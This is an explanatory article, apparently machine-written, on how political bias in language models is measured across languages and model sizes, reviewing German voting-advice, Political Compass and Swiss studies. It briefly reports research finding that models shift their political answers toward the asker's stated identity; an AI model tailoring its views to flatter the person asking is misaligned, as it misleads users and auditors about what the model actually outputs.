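# Political bias in language models across languages and model sizes

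## What is measured: direction, strength and consistency of political bias

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from a very large body of text how to predict and produce text. A model is politically biased if its answers tend to favour one side of a political question. Audits often find that models lean left. According to the survey of earlier work in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), the measured lean varies with the topic, the model's size and origin, the wording of the question and the local context.

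Political bias also varies with the language of the question. Researchers disagree about whether larger models are more strongly and more consistently biased than smaller ones. They also disagree about whether the differences between languages follow language families, a divide between Western and non-Western languages, or something else, such as press freedom or the amount of available training text. Some of the disagreement arises because researchers use several of these terms in different senses.

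### How a model learns from text in many languages

A language model is first trained to predict text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more probable. Model size is the number of parameters, so a 7B model has 7 billion. This stage produces a base model, which continues a text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. Developers train it further on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers to produce an instruction-tuned model, the kind used in chatbots. A political lean can enter at either stage, through opinions in the text or through the answers that the developer rewards.

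A model uses the same parameters for every language, so English training text can affect its answers in Russian. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, describe English as an internal pivot language for models trained mostly on English. They still expect a model to draw more on Chinese training text when asked a question in Chinese than when asked the same question in English, because the two languages use different tokens.

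Much of the raw training text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages. It holds over 300 billion pages, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), and English usually accounts for nearly half of a month's crawl. English makes up an even larger share of finished training sets. Few developers publish the figures, so Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated them. They had each model generate 100,000 passages without a prompt and counted the languages, assuming that a model's unprompted output resembles its training text. For Meta's Llama 2, which has published figures, the estimated ranking of languages correlated with the true one at 0.77 to 0.80.

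English made up 43% of a Common Crawl sample, but its estimated share in the Llama 3.1, Qwen and Gemma models ranged from 73% to 92%. Russian came second in the sample with almost 10%, but its estimated share in those models was 0.4% to 1.3%. Qwen3-32B also performed worse in Russian, solving 86% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 96% of the same problems in English.

A bigger model is not necessarily trained on a broader mix of languages. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) reports that languages other than English and Chinese made up 4% of the training text for a trillion-parameter model.

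### Three quantities

The direction of a bias is the side that a model's answers favour. Its strength is how far the answers are from a stated neutral reference. Cross-language consistency is how similar the model's answers to the same question are in different languages.

Suppose a questionnaire gives each model a score *s* in each language, from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right), with a neutral reference *r* = 0. The average of |*s* − *r*| across languages can measure intensity, and the gap between the highest and lowest *s* is a simple measure of inconsistency. The scores below are invented.

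| | English | Turkish | Hindi | Average score | Average distance from 0 | Gap between languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −2 | −2 | −3 | −2.3 | 2.3 | 1 |
| Model B | −7 | +1 | +6 | 0 | 4.7 | 13 |

Model A is more consistent than Model B and less biased. If all of Model A's scores moved five points to the left, to −7, −7 and −8, the gap would still be 1, but the average distance from zero would rise to 7.3. Model A would then be more biased than Model B, though still more consistent, so you can't infer a model's bias from its consistency, or the reverse. Model B's average score is also misleading because it is exactly neutral, although an English speaker and a Hindi speaker would encounter strong leans in opposite directions.

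*Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (2025) found that the political position of OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed fairly stable across languages, while that of GPT-3.5 drifted more in the regional languages. This stability did not make GPT-4 neutral, as it leaned left and libertarian in English.

A model can get the same overall score in two languages while giving different answers to individual questions. It might take the left-wing side on taxes and the right-wing side on immigration in English, then do the reverse in Turkish. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) therefore compared individual answers across languages and measured their overlap separately from the strength of the lean.

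"More consistently biased" can also mean that a model's lean stays the same when the wording changes, or that many models share the same lean. One can hold without the other in a single dataset. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write about 14 topics in 16 languages, with ten differently worded neutral requests for each combination. Differences among those ten texts accounted for 88% of all the variance, so the models' leans varied greatly with wording. Yet once the researchers averaged over the wordings, the pattern of ten models across languages and topics predicted that of the eleventh with a mean correlation of 0.61.

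A model's measured lean can also change with the asker's stated identity. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) found this in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* by giving three political questionnaires to six models and varying only that identity. They conclude that a model has a profile of responses to different people, which a single point on a scale describes badly.

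Distinguishing strength from consistency matters because studies have found opposite relationships between them. Elbouanani and colleagues found that larger models had stronger biases and more similar answers across languages. Amayuelas and colleagues found that models whose neutral texts shifted less between languages also treated the two sides of a topic more evenly. The second result comes from only 11 models, and its confidence interval nearly reaches zero.

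### Left, right and the choice of a neutral point

The left–right axis is mainly economic. Elbouanani and colleagues define left-wing parties as supporting social welfare, progressive taxation and smaller economic disparities, and right-wing parties as supporting free markets, limited government, national sovereignty and traditional institutions. National sovereignty and traditional institutions have little to do with economics, and many instruments add a second axis for social questions, which runs from libertarian (favouring personal freedom) to authoritarian (favouring order and obedience to authority). The Political Compass Test, a web questionnaire of 62 statements, places respondents on both axes. Neither axis fits every country's politics, and Elbouanani and colleagues needed a separate "big tent" category for parties that are hard to place.

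The intensity of a political bias is measured as a distance from a reference point. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that no neutral reference point exists, because moderate views are themselves a political position and staying silent favours whichever side is already stronger. They still think that developers can approximate neutrality by degrees. Researchers who measure intensity therefore have to choose a reference point, and they have chosen quite different ones.

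The simplest reference point for measuring political bias is the centre of the scale. On the Political Compass Test, that is zero on each axis, but where this point falls politically depends on which statements the test's makers included and how they weighted them.

Some studies measure bias by comparing models with actual political parties. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) compares models' answers with the positions of German parties and converts the agreement into imaginary seats in the German parliament, the Bundestag. It numbers the five parties by seating order, from −1 for Die Linke to +1 for the AfD, and averages over the seats. The Greens sit third of five, so a chamber made up entirely of Greens would score zero, which counts as neutral. The elected Bundestag scores to the right of zero, so every model in the study would look further left if measured from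 there. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen and Elderson Nosti, 2026) compares the votes a model predicts with recorded votes and places models and parties in the same two-dimensional space.

The public can also serve as the reference. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* proposes surveying people on each side of an issue and choosing the answer with the highest approval that all sides can reach at once. Andrew Hall of the Stanford Graduate School of Business and two coauthors asked users how slanted answers seemed to them. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, graded against the company's own idea of objectivity. The topics come from US party platforms and cultural disputes, which limits the test's use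 for politics in other countries, such as Indonesia.

Amayuelas and colleagues use a model's own writing as the reference point instead of an outside standard. They ask the model to write for a position, against it, and neutrally, all in one language, and they set the neutral point where the neutral text falls between the other two. This makes languages easier to compare, since nobody has to decide what counts as centrist in Thailand, but the measure does not show whether a shift goes left or right.

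The choice of reference affects consistency less than strength, provided the reference is the same in every language. Moving zero by two points changes each score's distance from zero but not the gaps between scores. If the reference were instead each country's public opinion, a model that gave identical answers in every language would be close to neutral in some languages and far from it in others.

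### Four ways to group languages

Studies that compare languages group them by family (languages with a common ancestor), by whether they are Western, by the amount of training text, or by the political system where people speak them. "Western" is a political label that in these studies mainly covers English, French, Spanish, German and other languages of Western Europe. The table shows the six languages that Elbouanani and colleagues tested and which ones they classified as Western. The percentages come from *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026).

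| Language | Family | Western? | Share of Common Crawl pages | Share of world's speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Indo-European | Yes | 42.1% | 18.5% |
| French | Indo-European | Yes | 4.4% | 3.8% |
| Spanish | Indo-European | Yes | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Russian | Indo-European | No | 6.5% | 3.1% |
| Chinese | Sino-Tibetan | No | 5.6% | 14.3% |
| Arabic | Afro-Asiatic | No | 0.7% | 4.1% |

Russian is the useful case because it belongs with English, French and Spanish by language family but with Chinese and Arabic by the political label. It is also one of the languages with the most available text after English. *FineWeb2* (2025), a collection of web text in languages other than English, contains 589 billion words of Russian, compared with 262 billion of Spanish and 221 billion of French. Developers use only a little of the Russian text, but they often use just as little French and Spanish.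 Takase and Honda estimate that Llama 3.1's training data is 0.4% Russian, 0.3% Spanish and 0.2% French.

Russian can be grouped with Chinese by political system, since both governments tightly control the press. Waight and colleagues argue that such control influences models through their training text. To test this across countries, they kept only languages with at least 70% of their speakers in one country and ranked the resulting 37 countries by media freedom. This rule excludes Spanish and Arabic, whose speakers live under many different governments.

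If a model's Russian answers resemble its French ones, language family or the amount of text could be the reason. If they resemble its Chinese ones, the reason could be the Western/non-Western divide or press freedom. Six languages are not enough to identify the reason, because grouping these six by family gives nearly the same result as grouping them by Western and non-Western, with Russian the only exception.

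Scores also differ widely between languages in the same group. Portuguese and Spanish are closely related and both count as Western, but *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) gives Portuguese a mean score of −2.49 and Spanish −0.03, on a scale where zero is neutral. Their 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. Neither language family nor the Western label can explain this difference.

### Size rarely changes alone

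Small and large models often also differ in age and training method, so a difference in their political bias may not be due to size alone. This problem affects Exler and colleagues' comparison of three size classes. Their larger models stood further left, but Llama 3 models also scored about 3 percentage points further left than Llama 2 models of similar size. The medium-sized models were DeepSeek R1 and Simplescaling S1, both recent and both trained to reason at length before answering, unlike the small Llama and Mistral models.

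Training text also changes between releases. About 2% of Llama 2's training text was in languages other than English, and 8% of Llama 3's was multilingual, according to *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025). The details for GPT-4 are not public, so its steadiness across Pakistani languages could come from its size, its data, its instruction tuning or a combination of these.

A better comparison uses two model sizes from the same release. Elbouanani and colleagues did this with Llama 3 (8B and 70B) and Qwen (7B and 72B). They had no access to the training text and assumed that it was similar within each pair. Even if it was, the larger model is usually better at tasks in general, which can affect its bias score. A model that is weak in a language may answer partly at random, and its score can then fall near the middle of the scale and look neutral.

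## Voting-advice questionnaires: German studies of model size

The Wahl-O-Mat is a popular German online voting advice tool that compares users' answers on policy statements with the positions of parties. Researchers have tested language models of different sizes on these statements, and the larger models have mostly given more left-leaning answers.

Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education publishes a new version of its voting-advice questionnaire, the Wahl-O-Mat, before each major election. A team of political scientists, statisticians, young voters and others chooses the statements, and each party sends in its official answers (Dormuth, Franke and colleagues, 2025, *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools*). The 38 statements for the 2025 federal election covered topics such as military aid for Ukraine and a minimum wage of 15 euros. Users agree, disagree or stay neutral,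 and can give double weight to the statements that matter most to them. Because the parties state their own positions, researchers don't have to decide which answer counts as left-wing.

The tool gives one point when the user and a party answer alike, half a point when only one of them is neutral, and nothing when they take opposite sides. The alignment is the average score over all statements. For example, a model that answers yes, neutral and no to three statements that a party supports earns 1, 0.5 and 0 points, so its alignment with that party is 50%. A model that is neutral on everything has an alignment of at least 50% with every party.

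### Getting a model to answer

Chatbots often decline to give political opinions, so researchers have to design prompts that elicit them. DeepSeek V3 responded to Dormuth and colleagues that an AI cannot give personal opinions, and it took positions only after they asked it to assume the role of a voter. Rettenberger, Reischl and Schutera (2024), in *Assessing Political Bias in Large Language Models*, allowed only "Yes", "Neutral" or "No". They also placed the words "My opinion in one word:" after the marker that ends the user's turn, so that the model would continue them as the start of its own answer.

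Studies also differ in how they score refusals. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2024), in *GermanPartiesQA*, recorded them as neutral, which earns at least half a point with every party. Kurtulus and Kruspe, in *Political Bias in Large Language Models*, counted them as a mismatch with every party. Critics object more broadly to forced choices because a one-word answer may not match what the model writes when it can answer freely.

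### The 2024 study: larger models take sides

Rettenberger and colleagues tested five open models in German and English on the 38 Wahl-O-Mat statements for the 2024 European election. The models were Mistral 7B, Llama 2 (7B and 70B) and Llama 3 (8B and 70B). Llama 3 70B was never neutral in either language. Llama 2 7B took positions in German, but its English answers were so consistently neutral that the Wahl-O-Mat could not match it with any party.

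Neutrality depended on the Llama release as well as the model's size. In English, Llama 2 70B was also mostly neutral, while the much smaller Llama 3 8B was never neutral, so the release mattered more than the size for these models.

The models' non-neutral answers mostly agreed with the left. In German, Llama 3 70B's answers aligned 88% with the Greens and 21% with the far-right AfD. Llama 3 8B's answers were more moderate, aligning 63% with the centre-left SPD and 30% with the AfD.

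Luca Rettenberger said in an interview for *Identifying Political Bias in AI*, in Communications of the ACM, that the larger models also took more consistent positions across English and German, though he did not know why. The team thought the results might differ between the languages because models behave more as intended in English, their main training language, or because the German training text has different political content.

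### The 2025 study and its seat score

Exler and colleagues, including all three of the earlier study's authors, repeated the test with the statements for the 2025 federal election. They added two 32B models, DeepSeek R1 and Simplescaling S1, to the original five.

Their score comes from the imaginary Bundestag described earlier, in which each party's seats are proportional to its alignment with the model. The party positions *p* are −1 for Die Linke (left), −0.5 for the SPD, 0 for the Greens, +0.5 for the centre-right CDU/CSU and +1 for the AfD. If *n* is a party's number of seats, the score is

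θ = Σ(*p* × *n*) / Σ*n*

Suppose a model's alignments give the five parties 24%, 23%, 23%, 17% and 13% of the seats, from left to right. Then θ = −24 − 11.5 + 0 + 8.5 + 13 = −14, which places the model 14% left of centre.

In practice, a model cannot score near 100%. Even a model that agreed with Die Linke on everything would agree with the SPD and the Greens on many statements, so those parties would get seats too. For the same reason, the paper's comparison between a model's score and that of the elected Bundestag is misleading. Voters give their whole party vote to one party, whereas θ divides each model's support among all five parties.

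The scores below are percentages left of centre, calculated from the party alignments that Exler and colleagues published. Three of the published alignments are given as 62.79%, which is impossible with 38 statements. The table uses 65.79% instead, which reproduces the paper's averages.

| Model | Size | German | English | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 7B | 5.1 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Llama 2 | 7B | 8.0 | 14.8 | 11.4 |
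| Llama 3 | 8B | 13.4 | 12.7 | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 32B | 15.0 | 11.5 | 13.3 |
| Simplescaling S1 | 32B | 13.0 | 17.1 | 15.1 |
| Llama 2 | 70B | 16.9 | 21.5 | 19.2 |
| Llama 3 | 70B | 22.8 | 24.8 | 23.8 |

The mean score was 9% for the 7B and 8B models, 14% for the 32B models and 22% for the 70B models. The 3-point difference between Llama 3 and Llama 2 came mostly from the 70B pair.

The average score was 13.5% in German and 15.0% in English. Individual models' scores differed between the two languages by 3.5 points on average, more than the 1.5-point gap between the averages, because some models scored higher in German and others in English. DeepSeek R1 and Mistral leaned further left in German, although one sentence in the paper mistakenly states the opposite.

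On average, the models gave about seven more neutral answers in German than in English. S1 gave 21 neutral answers in German and both Llama 3 models gave more than 20, but none of the three gave any in English. DeepSeek R1 was the exception, as it agreed with more statements in German and gave more neutral answers in English.

In the 2024 study, by contrast, English produced more neutral answers. Llama 3 70B was never neutral in German in 2024, but was neutral on more than half of the German statements in 2025. Both the statements and the prompt had changed between the two studies. The English prompt in the 2025 study included "Never explain yourself!", which the German prompt lacked, so some of the apparent effect of language could come from the instructions.

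### Does "large means left" hold?

The best evidence on model size comes from the two Llama pairs, because each compares models from the same maker and release. In both releases and both languages, the 70B model scored 7 to 12 points further left than the small one. That gap is well above the average effect of changing the language or the release.

The questionnaire has only 38 statements, so a few answers can produce such a gap. If a model reverses its answer to one statement that divides the left-wing parties from the right-wing ones, θ moves by about 2.7 points. The gap between the small and large Llama models therefore corresponds to about three or four reversed answers, and the average language shift corresponds to little more than one. Dormuth and colleagues found that answers can vary a lot between runs: when they gave GPT-4o every statement five times, its alignment with Die Linke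 had a standard deviation of 11.8 points.

The averages for the three size classes are weaker evidence. Each class has only two or three models, and Mistral lowers the average for the small models. Without it, that average would be 12%, only 2 points below that of the 32B models. Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek R1 have almost the same score, although R1 is four times as large.

Both 32B models are also reasoning models, unlike the others. DeepSeek made its 32B model by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B on text from the full R1, which has 671 billion parameters (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026, in *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector). S1 is also a retrained Qwen2.5 32B. Exler and colleagues compare the two as a Chinese and an American model and find little difference, but both started from the same Chinese model, so the comparison is a poor test of whether a model's origin matters.

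Neutral answers make the scores harder to interpret. Mistral was neutral on all but three statements in English, so its score of 2.4% could reflect either a weak lean or avoidance of the question. But neutrality cannot explain the whole effect of size, because neither Llama 3 model gave any neutral answers in English and their scores still differed by 12 points. Neutral answers also don't always pull a score towards the centre. Llama 3 8B gave more than 20 neutral answers in German and none in English, yet its score changed by less than one point. Parties are sometimes neutral too, so a neutral answer matches some of them better than others.

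The paper spaces the parties equally and puts the Greens at the exact centre. This is another arbitrary choice, since the paper describes the Greens as centre-left. If they shared the SPD's position, every score would be 10 to 13 points further left, but the order of the seven models would stay the same. The choice therefore affects how biased the models look more than it affects the comparison of sizes.

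In this study, larger models leaned more strongly, but their overall scores were about as consistent across German and English as those of smaller models. The average shift in θ between the two languages was 3.4 points for the small models, 3.8 for the 32B models and 3.3 for the 70B models.

### Larger and commercial models

Results from models much larger than 70B suggest that the effect of size on the lean levels off. Dormuth and colleagues tested DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters, the same as the full R1. Its alignments were 78% with Die Linke, 86% with the SPD, 85% with the Greens, 45% with the CDU/CSU and 25% with the AfD. These convert to a θ of about 23% left of centre, compared with 24% for Llama 3 70B. GPT-4o, whose size OpenAI has not published, comes out at about 22%. The comparison is rough because the prompts differed from those of Exler and colleagues and the alignments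 included double weights.

The third model in that study, a 70B version of R1 built on Llama, scored about 16%, well below the 24% of Llama 3 70B. Two models of equal size and similar ancestry can therefore still differ considerably.

Batzner and colleagues used far more statements, 418 from eleven German elections. They compared two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, and asked every question ten times. All six models leaned towards the left and the Greens. The more powerful OpenAI and Cohere models aligned more with the SPD, the Greens and Die Linke than their predecessors did. This supports a link between capability and political lean, but the stronger models were also newer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

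Kurtulus and Kruspe put the 2025 statements to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo), Grok 3 mini and DeepSeek's chat model, 100 times each. They counted only exact matches with a party's position, so a neutral answer scored zero when the party agreed or disagreed with the statement.

| Model and language | Greens | SPD | CDU/CSU | AfD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, German | 84% | 76% | 45% | 26% |
| ChatGPT, English | 58% | 55% | 26% | 11% |
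| DeepSeek, German | 63% | 71% | 50% | 26% |
| DeepSeek, English | 39% | 42% | 24% | 11% |
| Grok, English | 66% | 63% | 37% | 11% |

ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok were all closest to the Greens or the SPD and furthest from the AfD, even though Grok's developer, xAI, has said it wants the model to be less "woke". For ChatGPT and DeepSeek, German prompts raised agreement with all of these parties, on the right as well as the left. One possible reason is that the models gave fewer neutral answers in German, and parties rarely take neutral positions. The gap between agreement with the Greens and agreement with the AfD was also wider in German, by 11 points for ChatGPT and 9 for DeepSeek. The models that Exler and colleagues tested leaned further left in English on average, so the two studies differ on which language produces the stronger lean.

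Dalerci and colleagues used the Wahl-O-Mat to test knowledge instead of opinion. They asked 39 models, in German, how each party had answered the statements in four federal elections. Large models were generally more accurate. The small European models had a median accuracy of 31%, about what you would get by guessing among three options. But GPT-4o Mini, which the benchmark classes as small, tied with the full R1 for first place at 67%. The published version of *GermanPartiesQA* reports that models are especially unreliable on centrist parties. Small models may therefore lean less partly because they understand the statements less well.

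### Tests from other countries

In *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) tested how stable models' positions are. They collected 239 statements from voting advice applications in seven European countries and gave English translations to six models, including Llama 2 at 7B, 13B and 70B. They also reworded, negated and reversed the statements, and sampled 30 answers to each prompt.

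The larger Llama 2 models answered much more consistently. The 7B model gave the same answer under all six versions of the instructions for 36% of the statements, the 13B model for 52% and the 70B model for 75%. A model that agrees with a statement should reject its negation, but the 7B model did this no better than chance. The 70B model did better, though still far worse than human respondents. Ceron and colleagues conclude that researchers can reliably claim a left-wing lean only for models with at least 20 billion parameters.

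A model that agrees with everything could also look left-wing in such a test, because left-wing parties support more of the statements than right-wing parties do. The researchers therefore looked separately at the statements the models rejected. All the models still matched left-wing parties best, and Llama 2 70B had the widest gap between left and right. However, the researchers counted only answers that had passed every reliability test. Larger models have more of these answers, which may have widened their gaps. The larger models also favoured law-and-order policies, which are usually associated with the right.

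Newer models mostly lean the same way. In early 2026, researchers in Denmark tested models from the ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families, and all of them were at the political centre or to its left, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026).

Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models the Swiss questionnaire Smartvote in German. All fell in a narrow centre-left cluster. On the main left–right axis, they varied less than members of parliament do within most major parties. In 12 comparisons of an older and a newer model, the newer one was further left in six and further right in six, so newer models were not generally further left, unlike in the Llama comparison. Barmettler does not report a test of size, but such a tight cluster makes a large effect unlikely.

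The study also asked leading models how they would vote in 48 Swiss referendums, using official summaries in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 98% of the votes. Mistral Large did so on only 50%, despite having 675 billion parameters. It answered yes to 17% of the proposals in German and 82% in Romansh, though it refused to answer many of the Romansh questions.

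The left-wing lean largely disappeared in the referendums. Most models' votes were closest to the positions of centre and centre-right parties, and a model's Smartvote position did not predict its referendum votes. Barmettler suggests that models endorse progressive principles but reject many concrete changes, which left-wing parties propose more often. In German, Grok and Mistral voted no on most proposals, whether progressive or conservative.

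A model's own answers may also be a poor guide to the advice it gives voters. In the Danish study, the models' answers put them close to parties such as the Social Democrats and The Alternative. The researchers also asked chatbots to recommend parties to fictitious voters based on real candidates' answers. According to the University of Copenhagen, the chatbots recommended three other parties disproportionately often: the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the right-wing Liberal Alliance. Some models never recommended the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats as a first choice.

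## The Political Compass Test in dozens of languages

The Political Compass Test names no parties and has official versions in many languages, whereas a voting advice application usually covers one election in one or two languages. Researchers have therefore used the test to compare models' answers in up to 33 languages. Larger models mostly score further to the libertarian left. Findings conflict on whether larger models are also more consistent across languages, partly because some models seem to have given the same answer to every statement.

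### How the test turns answers into a position

The test's 62 statements cover the economy, personal values, wider society, world affairs, religion and sex, and include "The rich are too highly taxed." Respondents answer "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree". Unlike the Wahl-O-Mat, the test offers no neutral answer, so a model with no clear position still has to agree or disagree.

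Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, used a reverse-engineered version of the scoring. Each answer has a weight *w*. Seventeen statements count towards the economic score and the other 45 towards the social score:

economic score = 0.38 + Σ*w* / 8

social score = 2.41 + Σ*w* / 19.5

Both scores run from −10 to +10. Negative scores mean left-wing on the economic axis and libertarian on the social axis, so a position of (−3, −4) is moderately left-wing and libertarian.

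A respondent who strongly disagrees with all 62 statements without reading them scores 0.00 on the economic axis and −4.36 on the social axis, which is libertarian. The economic answers cancel out because agreeing is left-wing on some statements and right-wing on others, whereas agreeing with the social statements is more often authoritarian. A model that tends to reject statements will therefore look libertarian, and one that tends to accept them will look authoritarian.

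### Larger models lean further left

Gurgurov and colleagues compared models of different sizes within three families: Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B), Qwen3 (8B, 14B and 32B) and Aya Expanse (8B and 32B), which Cohere built for multilingual use. They tested the models in 14 languages, using the official translations of the statements and 11 wordings of the instruction.

In every family, the larger models scored further to the libertarian left. Aya 8B's positions were near the centre, in several quadrants, while nearly all of Aya 32B's formed a tight cluster on the libertarian left. Llama 70B was clearly further left than Llama 8B, which was fairly centrist.

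In *Navigating the Political Compass*, Helwe, Balalau and Ceolin (2025) gave 15 models the Political Compass Test in 33 official languages of the world's 50 most populous countries. They translated the test with Google Translate, asked each model for five answers to each statement and used the most common one. A model received a score in a language only if it gave a valid answer to every statement, which happened in 364 of the 495 combinations of model and language.

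The table shows the three model families that developers publish in several sizes. Spread is the average distance between a model's position in each language and its average position across languages.

| Model | Size | Average position, all languages | Spread | Position in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2B | (−0.09, −0.48) | 2.95 | (0.25, −3.13) |
| Gemma 2 | 9B | (−1.40, −2.38) | 3.13 | (−3.38, −5.69) |
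| Gemma 2 | 27B | (−2.09, −3.33) | 3.63 | (−5.38, −6.31) |
| Llama 3.2 | 3B | (−0.28, −1.08) | 2.66 | (1.13, 2.36) |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | (−0.01, −2.48) | 2.54 | (−0.38, −5.18) |
| Llama 3.3 | 70B | (−2.70, −2.36) | 3.80 | (−3.25, −3.08) |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5B | (−0.26, 0.22) | 2.91 | (−2.13, −1.03) |
| Qwen2.5 | 3B | (−0.51, −1.44) | 2.92 | (0.00, −4.10) |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | (−1.24, −1.15) | 3.61 | no valid score |
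| Qwen2.5 | 14B | (−1.50, −1.81) | 3.42 | (−5.38, −5.69) |
| Qwen2.5 | 72B | (−1.55, −1.95) | 3.51 | (−4.50, −4.15) |

In all three families, larger models have average positions further from the centre. Gemma 2B's average is almost exactly central, but its positions in individual languages are typically about three points from that average, in different directions.

The pattern is less regular in English. Economic scores move steadily left with size in Gemma and Llama, but Qwen 72B is less left-wing than Qwen 14B. GPT-4o, at (−4.50, −5.44), is also less left-wing than the cheaper GPT-4o mini, at (−5.25, −6.51). As in the German studies, the left-wing lean does not seem to keep growing among the most capable models.

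### Models that give one answer throughout

Helwe and colleagues noticed that every model with a score in Thai had answered "strongly disagree" to all 62 statements, which gave each a score of exactly (0.00, −4.36). They suspected a translation problem. The same score appears for some models in Amharic, Malay, Turkmen and other languages.

Three more exact scores recur across unrelated languages and models: (0.00, 4.36), (0.38, 2.41) and (−0.25, −2.41). The most likely explanation is that each comes from giving one of the other three answers to every question. The score (0.38, 2.41), for instance, is just the two constants in the formula, with nothing added by the answers. Together, the four scores account for 57 of the 364 results, or 16%.

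These scores are much more common among the smallest models. Gemma 2B has one of them in 11 of its 27 languages and Qwen 1.5B in 9 of its 26, compared with 2 of 23 for Gemma 27B and 3 of 28 for Qwen 72B. Since all four scores are within 0.4 points of the economic centre, a model that can't handle a language will often look economically moderate in it. This exaggerates the effect of size on the all-language averages. None of the English results has one of these scores, so they don't explain the shift in English.

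The German results are also suspicious. All 14 models scored in German came out near the economic centre and clearly authoritarian, with social scores between 2.41 and 4.67. Llama 3.3 70B's social score was −3.08 in English and 4.46 in German. Gurgurov and colleagues used the official German translation and found no significant difference between Llama 3.1 70B's social scores in the two languages. An error in translating the test or reading the answers seems more plausible than 14 models from several developers all leaning authoritarian in German.

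The German scores cast doubt on the idea that press freedom explains the differences between languages. Thirteen of the 14 models with a score in Chinese came out as authoritarian, which could reflect the effect of Chinese censorship on the training text, but the German scores are similar and Germany has a free press.

In a table by Gurgurov and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 29.3 unusable answers in Russian and 0.5 in English. The table's caption indicates that these are counts, which would mean nearly half of the Russian answers were unusable, but the paper's text gives the same numbers as percentages. Llama 70B did better in Russian, at 9.9, but larger models did not always do better. In Persian, the figure was 24.8 for Aya 32B and 7.8 for Aya 8B.

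### Are larger models more consistent across languages?

Gurgurov and colleagues report that scores mostly varied less between languages in the larger models. But they also report that more pairs of languages had significantly different social scores in the larger models, which seems to contradict this. Out of 91 possible pairs among 14 languages, the number with significant differences rose from 28 in Aya 8B to 53 in Aya 32B, from 16 in Qwen 8B to 43 in Qwen 32B, and from 19 in the smaller Llama model to 31 in the larger one.

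Both results can be true. A difference between languages is significant if it is large compared with the differences between the 11 wordings. If a larger model's answers vary less with wording, even a small gap between languages can be significant. The number of significant pairs therefore does not measure how far apart the languages are.

Helwe and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about variation. In the table above, the largest model of each family has a wider spread than the smallest. They suggest that larger models follow the prompt more closely, so their answers change more when the prompt does. Repeated answers could also produce this result, because a model that keeps giving the same answer barely moves on the economic axis.

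This problem mostly does not affect English, French, Italian, Spanish and Russian. Across these five languages, the spread calculated from the published scores falls from 2.2 points in the smallest Qwen model to 1.8 in the largest. It also falls in Llama, from 2.6 to 2.3, but rises in Gemma, from 1.8 to 3.0. The finding that larger models are less consistent therefore depends on which languages the comparison includes.

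Repeated answers also affect the study's comparison of nationality and language. The researchers asked the questions in English while assigning the model a nationality, for example with the words "As an Italian citizen". Nationality moved the models' scores by 1.24 points on average, and language moved them by 3.15. The researchers conclude that language matters more, but some of the larger shift between languages comes from failed tests, which weren't a problem for the nationality prompts because the models had no trouble answering in English.

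A third study compares two generations of OpenAI models. *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* covers 13 models in Urdu, Punjabi, Pashto, Sindhi and Balochi. Native speakers translated the statements and adapted them to Pakistani politics. The models gave their opinions in their own words, and a smaller language model then sorted each opinion into one of the test's four answers.

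The paper describes GPT-4 as steadier across languages than GPT-3.5, but its published scores show the reverse:

| Model | Urdu | Punjabi | Pashto | Sindhi | Balochi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | (0.50, −0.10) | (1.38, 1.95) | (−0.13, 2.10) | (1.00, 1.49) | (1.38, 1.03) |
| GPT-4 | (−1.00, −1.23) | (1.75, 1.08) | (0.13, 2.00) | (2.38, 0.97) | (1.25, 2.10) |

GPT-4's scores span 3.4 points on the economic axis and 3.3 on the social axis, compared with 1.5 and 2.2 for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 is also further from the centre on average, at 2.1 points compared with 1.7. The study therefore gives no good evidence that the more capable model is steadier.

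I would not read much into the reverse either, because the scores are unstable. GPT-4 Turbo's economic score in Balochi is 2.88 in one table and −2.38 in another table of the same paper. The models looked more libertarian in English, but the English version used the original statements, while the Pakistani versions used adapted ones.

### Do related languages score alike?

Gurgurov and colleagues found that models usually gave some of their most left-wing and libertarian answers in English. Answers in Turkish, Slovenian and Romanian were often nearer the centre or further right, depending on the model. Aya 8B's Turkish answers were firmly in the authoritarian-right quadrant. Turkish is one of the 23 languages that Aya officially supports, so a lack of support cannot explain this result.

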